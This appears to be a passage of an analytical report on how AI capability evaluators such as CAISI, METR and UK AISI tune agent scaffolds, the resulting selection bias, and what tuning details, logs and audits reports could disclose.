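CAISI runs all the models it compares in the same scaffold. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and several American models in the ReAct agent that comes with Inspect, with equal token budgets on each benchmark. It had committed to the benchmarks beforehand, so it could not drop those on which DeepSeek did well. It concluded that V4 was about eight months behind the best American models, whereas DeepSeek's own results suggested about two.

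This commitment did not cover the scaffold or the prompts. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of its prompt, scaffold and token budget. To rule out configuration errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. This was a sensible check of how CAISI was running the model, but it could not reveal a poor match between the model and an agent scaffold, because GPQA-Diamond doesn't use a scaffold.

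Using the same scaffold for every model is easy to describe and prevents an evaluator from giving one model more attention than another, but it can still favour some models. In METR's preliminary results, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did better in different scaffolds. DeepSeek-V3 had needed a more elaborate scaffold than a simple loop. DeepSeek-V4 may not share this weakness, but CAISI could find out by running all the models in a second scaffold on a sample of tasks.

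CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how difficult it is to define equal treatment. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, CAISI used a prompt supplied by the developer, Z.ai, and reports that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. These were not agent tests, but the same difficulty arises with agents. The scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match, after rounding, those CAISI published in May, before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so CAISI probably reused them and probably never gave the two older models Z.ai's prompt. GLM-5.2 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on two of the three sets but would have lost on all three without the prompt.

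CAISI could reasonably reply that it applies the same rule to all open-weight models, giving each one its developer's recommended settings. That is fair for measuring what a model's users will get, but less fair for comparing mathematical ability, since a similar prompt might have helped the other models too.

On ExploitBench, where agents try to exploit 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, CAISI tuned its scaffold to match the benchmark's public version. Tuning towards a published design leaves less room for selection bias than tuning towards a high score. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published about two weeks after the GLM-5.2 assessment, gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on this benchmark, compared with 21.4% in the earlier assessment. The difference, about two standard errors, may be due to chance or to a change in the scaffold,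 the number of runs or the budget. The joint assessment does not describe the scaffold or prompts.

### Ten attempts at one network

UK AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on such multi-step attacks. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's May results for a newer version of the model. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

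One success on Cooling Tower shows that the model can carry out such an attack, but the success rates are less certain. Six successes in ten attempts give a 95% confidence interval of about 31 to 83%, and that interval doesn't account for selection among configurations. To attribute an improvement between two versions to the model, readers also need to know that the scaffold and the token limit stayed the same.

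Evaluators can't easily hold back part of a cyber range for testing. An agent must complete the early steps to reach the later ones, so an evaluator who tunes on the first half has tuned on part of the test. With two ranges, she could tune on one and test on the other, but she would then have only one range for the test, and it would be expensive to replace.

An earlier joint report, in which US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before its release, has a section on how the UK institute ran its agent tests of software and AI development. Such a section is a natural place for a search history. (US AISI was the former name of CAISI.)

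### Disclosure and the evaluators' own guidance

A dash in the table marks information missing from the passages discussed.

| Report or procedure | Configurations tried | Tasks that guided the choice | Freezing | Treatment of compared models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, 2024 enhancement study | Partly: four scaffolds of its own | Tasks outside the test set | Partly: no development on test tasks | More tuning for GPT-4 than for GPT-3.5 |
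| METR, DeepSeek-V3, general tasks | Partly: at least two scaffolds | Development suite | Partly: held-out test suite | Less tuning time than for other models |
| METR, DeepSeek-V3, RE-Bench | Partly: at least two scaffolds | No development suite | – | Separate tuning for each model |
| METR, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Partly: three scaffolds | – | – | – |
| METR, routine for time horizons | – | Small development set | Partly: tuning before the test | Choice of scaffold for each model |
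| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | – | – |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | – | Partly: benchmarks fixed in advance | Same scaffold and token budgets |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Partly: mathematics with and without Z.ai's prompt | – | – | Same agent scaffold, but probably different mathematics prompts |
| UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 | – | – | – | Same token limit on The Last Ones |

METR's routine follows its guidelines on separating tuning tasks from test tasks, and METR discloses in its DeepSeek-V3 report that it had no development suite for RE-Bench. The guidelines don't require a count of configurations, so omitting the count doesn't breach them. Under the guidelines, evaluators should use the best scaffold available or justify another choice, and the comparison with Claude Code and Codex justifies METR's choice for two models.

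The public reports are weaker evidence about the institutes' practice. UK AISI's protocol has researchers share failed techniques with colleagues, so the institute may hold detailed records that its public posts don't mention. CAISI's check against published scores matches the advice of the international network to which it contributes. CAISI describes a separate development set for choosing the attacks in its tests of hijacked agents, but doesn't describe one for the agents in its capability tests. For Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI (2025) refers readers to the methodology section of an earlier report on DeepSeek's models. None of these evaluations shows whether CAISI kept logs of discarded prompts, as the network advises.

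### Equal effort

A frozen run on held-out tasks removes selection bias, but a comparison between two models is still unfair if one was tuned more than the other. In the earlier example, the laboratory tried 20 configurations with true success rates averaging 35% and chose one with a true rate of about 44%. If it tried only one configuration with an equally capable older model, the new model would lead by about nine points on held-out tasks, solely because the laboratory tried more configurations with it.

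Such an imbalance in tuning can change which model ranks higher only when the gap between them is small. In CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, GPT-5 led by 73.5% to 40.0% on Cybench, so a nine-point gain from extra tuning wouldn't change the order. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 led by only 63.0% to 56.2%, so the same gain could change it.

Evaluators can equalise the scaffold, the number of configurations, the hours of work, or the rule for choosing among a fixed set of scaffolds. CAISI uses a shared scaffold, which shows how models perform under identical conditions. METR chooses a scaffold for each model, which comes closer to what a capable user could achieve. But this requires similar effort on each model, and METR says it spent less time on DeepSeek-V3 than on other models. Evaluators could serve both purposes by running every model in the same two or three scaffolds and publishing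 all the scores. Readers could then compare models within one scaffold or compare each model's best result, though choosing the best result introduces a little selection bias.

### Two weeks with a model

A time-horizon evaluation, including the tuning, typically takes METR at least one to two weeks. It had about that long for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. According to METR, it received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and a second version on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the second version was final. The next day, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and said METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November.

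Under such a schedule, an evaluator will probably try fewer configurations, which reduces selection bias but raises the risk of under-elicitation. She may also be tempted to skip the development set and repair the agent on the test tasks. If she has access to an early version of the model, she could use it to develop the scaffold on the tuning tasks, then freeze the scaffold and run the final model only on the test tasks. The early version might need different prompts, though, so her report should state which version she used for tuning.

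METR partly made up for its lack of time by asking OpenAI for written assurances. OpenAI stated that it had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. The assurance is useful because a developer has usually spent much longer with its model than an outside evaluator has. But METR did not verify the assurance independently, and it does not cover techniques that improve performance only moderately.

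Evaluators face constraints besides short access. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists eleven reports from September 2024 to November 2025 and marks three as having no company involvement. All three cover models from DeepSeek or Qwen, whose weights anyone can download, so no developer set a deadline for the tests. METR still gave DeepSeek-V3 less tuning than other models. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the model was hosted. They published their assessment a week after the model's release, before its weights were due to be available.

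Developers' control over access can also affect what evaluators publish. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI had to approve the reports. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that it changed none of its conclusions as a result. A count of METR's own prompts seems unlikely to reveal OpenAI's secrets. The Codex setup guide is a harder case, because it may contain advice that OpenAI learned by tuning agents on benchmarks. An evaluator who followed such a guide would be using the results of that tuning without knowing which tasks were involved. METR could ask OpenAI to name those tasks, as it already asks about elicitation techniques.

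## Expert opinion, costs and the case for withholding details

Evaluation reports omit some details because of contracts and deadlines. People in the field also disagree about what a report should contain, and some have good reasons to leave details out.

Evals-Consensus, an initiative to build agreement on evaluation practice, used a Delphi survey to find out which practices experts would endorse. In such a survey, anonymous experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's answers along the way, which is supposed to help them reach a consensus (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, 2023). Evals-Consensus then released its first guidance and a public statement signed by individuals and organisations, according to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026). A summary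 on the website Digg, apparently of the same survey, reports 121 participants in four groups and agreement on 27 of 32 practices. Participants disagreed about specific data splits and hold-outs but were moving towards accepting pre-registration of development plans.

### The draft items on tuning

Reuel and colleagues, one of whom is affiliated with Evals-Consensus, published a list of 32 "Delphi items" with their Evaluation Cards. This is probably the list the participants rated, though the final wording may differ.

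The item on hold-outs, "Explain data partitioning, holdouts, and revision controls", covers how the evaluator separated pilot, tuning, evaluation and hold-out tasks, and what rules governed changes after the split. Participants may have objected to dividing the tasks in a particular way, not to explaining the division. An evaluator with 50 expensive agent tasks has good reason to resist a fixed hold-out, because a test on only a few of them is imprecise. The evaluator could still disclose the tuning data by writing "we tuned on all 50 tasks and held none back."

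The item on pre-registering development concerns plans made before anyone builds the evaluation, so growing support for it is weak evidence of support for freezing an agent. A separate item covers a plan made after the evaluation is built but before anyone uses it, which would set out hypotheses, methods and decision rules.

Several of the more detailed questions relate to tuning. Evaluators would report the elicitation strategy they used, including any scaffold, and how it differed from their plan. They would also explain how they handled multiple comparisons and flexible choices in the analysis, and disclose whether they had run the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it. But none of the list's more than 100 questions covers how many configurations the evaluator tried, so participants could have approved all 32 items without endorsing that disclosure.

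The literature behind the list may explain the gap. Reuel and colleagues classed only seven of their 730 recommendations as mainly about prompting and elicitation. They also excluded agent testing from their review, although they expect most of the recommendations to apply to agents.

A Delphi survey can show what its participants will endorse, and these participants were not a random sample of evaluators. When the initiative began, AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) invited readers to volunteer on its website, which may have attracted people who already wanted common rules. More importantly, even unanimous agreement would not show that a practice makes scores more accurate. To test that, researchers could randomly assign teams to publish their search histories or report as usual, then run every team's agent on fresh tasks. If disclosure improves accuracy,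 the disclosing teams' published scores should be closer to their scores on the fresh tasks than the other teams' are.

Government institutes have reached a looser agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarises what the International Network's members discussed in San Diego in 2025. They agreed that evaluators should report each evaluation separately and describe the elicitation they carried out. They left open what evaluators should prioritise, what information they should share, how flexible report templates should be, whether evaluations should start from a model of how harm might occur, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone. Members still had open questions about evaluating agents at their 2026 meeting in Seoul, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026).

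### Staff time and computation

Evaluators have limited money, staff and time, so every extra requirement takes resources from other work. AI Evaluation Digest describes a policy forum in *Science* in which experts from the EU AI Office and other institutions propose a proportionality test for evaluations. Under this test, an evaluation should be suitable and necessary for its purpose, and its burden should be balanced against its effectiveness. The test is also useful for disclosures.

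Readers need to know which configurations an evaluator tried even to interpret statistics that evaluators already publish. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes that almost all evaluations include confidence intervals, giving the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74 to 89%. The interval is calculated as if the evaluator ran one configuration chosen in advance. It would be the same if 83% was the best score among 20 equally good, independent configurations, but the true rate would then probably be about 75%, close to the bottom of the interval.

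The burden depends on whether evaluators only have to disclose the work they did or also have to do more. Kapoor and colleagues spent an average of about $1.84 per agent attempt. At that price, a laboratory that tries 20 configurations on 35 tuning tasks spends about $1,290, and running the frozen configuration on 12 test tasks adds about $22. Reporting these runs requires no further computation.

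Some agents cost far more to run. ARC Prize's test of GPT-6 Astra in the Provider Adapter harness cost about $19,000, so running a second configuration as a baseline might cost nearly as much. This expense is a reasonable objection to requiring baseline runs, but not to disclosing runs the evaluator has already paid for.

Staff time is the larger expense. Spending five minutes on a log entry after each of 24 runs adds up to two hours. Reconstructing the log from memory a month later would take longer and produce a worse record. But even a rough count is useful, because the bias grows slowly with the number of configurations. For the invented laboratory with 50 tasks and equally good configurations, the best of 15 would score about 12 points too high and the best of 25 about 13.6 points. An evaluator who kept no log could write "about 20, from memory" without misleading readers much.

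The objection that disclosure takes too much time is stronger against long forms, which evaluators tend to ignore, as Reuel and colleagues warned. Answering every question on the Delphi list would take much longer than writing three sentences about tuning.

### Methods that help attackers or competitors

A scaffold that is good for testing whether an agent can break into networks is also good for breaking into them. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada wants evaluators to share as much as they can by default, but to withhold from the public any feature of an evaluation that could help someone misuse a model. It wants them to describe such features publicly only in general terms, so that readers can't infer the techniques.

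A laboratory testing a model's hacking ability could apply this to its tuning record, with a different level of detail for each of the department's three audiences:

| Information | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations tried | "20, plus four incomplete runs" | Score of every configuration on every task | Score of every configuration |
| Tuning data | "35 private tasks, separate from the 12 test tasks" | The tasks, under suitable controls | A general description |
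| Freezing | "Before the first test run" | Date and a copy of the frozen code | Date |
| Prompts and tools | A general description | Full text | Details that help to fix a weakness |

The public column includes all three proposed disclosures but no prompt, tool or task. A reader could use it to estimate the selection bias, and an attacker would learn almost nothing about how to build the agent.

Disclosing how an agent was tuned could help attackers slightly. If a laboratory reports a high score after trying only one configuration, attackers learn that the model needs little tuning. They could infer most of this from the score alone, but for the most dangerous abilities a laboratory could reasonably send the score and the number of configurations tried to a government and publish neither. A description of the tuning data could also help attackers if it named a public dataset that had proved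 especially useful. Describing the dataset only as "a public set of security exercises" would be safer, and readers would still learn that the test tasks were not used for tuning.

Commercial secrets raise similar difficulties. A company that sells a coding agent may want to protect the prompts it has invested in. It may also have tuned the agent on customers' files that it has promised not to identify, but it could still write "private customer tasks, none of them in the benchmark." An exact freezing date might reveal when an unreleased model existed, but readers only need to know that the company froze the agent before the test. The number of configurations gives competitors some idea of how much the company spends on tuning. If that worries the company, it could publish a range such as 10 to 30. The ends of that range correspond to biases of about 11 and 14 points under the assumptions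 used above, so readers would lose little information.

These answers don't cover a full search history. The reasons for each change are often the most informative part of a log, and also the most likely to describe a dangerous or valuable technique. The case for withholding a complete log is therefore much stronger than the case for withholding a summary.

### Test tasks in training data

If evaluators publish their test tasks, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or not. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that developers can also use published tasks to generate similar ones for training. It concludes that evaluators can substantially reduce this risk only by withholding a large proportion of a test set, although they still disagree about how much to withhold.

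The number of variants tried, a general description of the tuning data and the date the scaffold was frozen contain no task text, so disclosing them can't leak the test. A log of results needn't leak it either. AI Evaluation Digest argues that the field needs results for every item in as much detail as possible, and an evaluator can supply these by giving each task a random label and listing which configurations solved it. Transcripts can leak the test because they usually contain the task and sometimes the answer. Notes explaining each change also need care, since a note such as "the agent missed the second password in task 14" reveals part of that task.

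The department suggests using withheld tasks as a control. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on the withheld ones, it may have seen the published ones in training. But an agent can show the same gap because someone tuned its scaffold on the published tasks. Suppose an agent solves 60% of the published tasks and 45% of the withheld ones, with enough tasks in each group to rule out chance. If readers know that the evaluator never used the published tasks for tuning, they have more reason to suspect the training data. Otherwise they can't tell the two explanations apart, so disclosing the tuning data makes the department's check more useful.

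Keeping tasks private may protect a benchmark less than evaluators hope. AI Evaluation Digest summarises an analysis of 60 benchmarks, half of which were saturated (their scores no longer distinguished the best models well). The main factors were a benchmark's age and test set size, and private test sets gave no robust protection against saturation. Benchmarks also saturate when models really improve, so this result doesn't show that private tasks fail to prevent leaks. It does suggest that secrecy can't replace information about how developers prepared for the test.

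### Rigid templates

A standard form makes reports easier to compare, but it can also lead to less honest reporting. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada warns that overly rigid approaches may encourage gaming or limit innovation.

The number of configurations is easy to game because evaluators can count the same work in different ways. If a template has space for only one number and readers distrust high numbers, an evaluator has an incentive to count ten prompt edits as one configuration. PREP-Eval avoids this problem by letting evaluators describe and justify changes in their own words.

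A template could instead have evaluators answer three questions in a sentence or two: what did you try, and how did you count it; which tasks did you look at while deciding; and what changed after your first run on the test tasks? Someone who used an unmodified public scaffold could answer "one configuration, no tuning by us, no changes." Evaluators should also be allowed to answer "not recorded." Readers would then know that nobody can estimate the bias, whereas an empty box could mean that the evaluator did no tuning, forgot the question or preferred not to answer.

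### Outside checks on private logs

Readers of a public summary of a private log have to trust whoever wrote it. A laboratory that compared 200 configurations on the test tasks could claim to have tried five on a separate tuning set, and readers could not tell. For scores that affect important decisions, an outside auditor could read the full log in confidence and publish a short statement confirming how many configurations were tried, what data was used for tuning, and that the scaffold was frozen before evaluation.

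Organisations that might do this kind of work are beginning to set standards. In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard on the minimum operating conditions for independent third-party evaluations. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, RAND and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), and the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) says AVERI launched in January 2026 under the policy researcher Miles Brundage. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls AI auditing "developing but still immature."

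An auditor can do some of the checking after the test. The Delphi list from Reuel and colleagues mentions publishing a hash of a private preregistration. A hash is a code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Before the test, the laboratory writes down its frozen configuration and plan, adds a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents by trial and error, and publishes the hash with a date. After the test, it gives the file to an auditor, who recomputes the hash. If the two hashes match, the laboratory wrote the file before the test and hasn't altered it since.

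A laboratory could still publish hashes of ten different plans in ten places and later reveal only the plan that worked best. A single public register would prevent this if it showed how many plans each laboratory had submitted. A hash also doesn't prove that the laboratory followed the plan, or that it hadn't tuned the agent on the test tasks before writing the plan.

The hardest thing to verify is that a log is complete. An auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the log with records the evaluator doesn't control, such as bills from the company that hosts the model. If an agent uses a million tokens per task on average, 20 configurations on 35 tasks should use about 700 million tokens. If the bill is for twice that many, the log may be missing runs, though the extra tokens could have an innocent explanation, such as another project on the same account. The auditor could also rerun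 a few randomly chosen discarded configurations to check whether their logged scores are plausible.

A developer that tests its own model receives no such bill, so the auditor would need access to its internal computing records, which the developer controls and may regard as more sensitive than the log. This is much more intrusive than reading a report, so it makes sense only for the most important scores. AI Evaluation Digest describes a related proposal by Brundage, who would concentrate policy on the most catastrophic risks and make auditing the leading companies a priority.

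Cryptographic methods may eventually reduce how much an auditor has to see. Secure computation lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. According to MINT Lab, OpenMined demonstrated it in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but used GPT-2 rather than a current model and five rows of a biology dataset rather than a confidential benchmark. A similar system could count the configurations in a log and check that no tuning tasks appeared in the test set without revealing the prompts, but it could not detect runs that the laboratory left out of the log.
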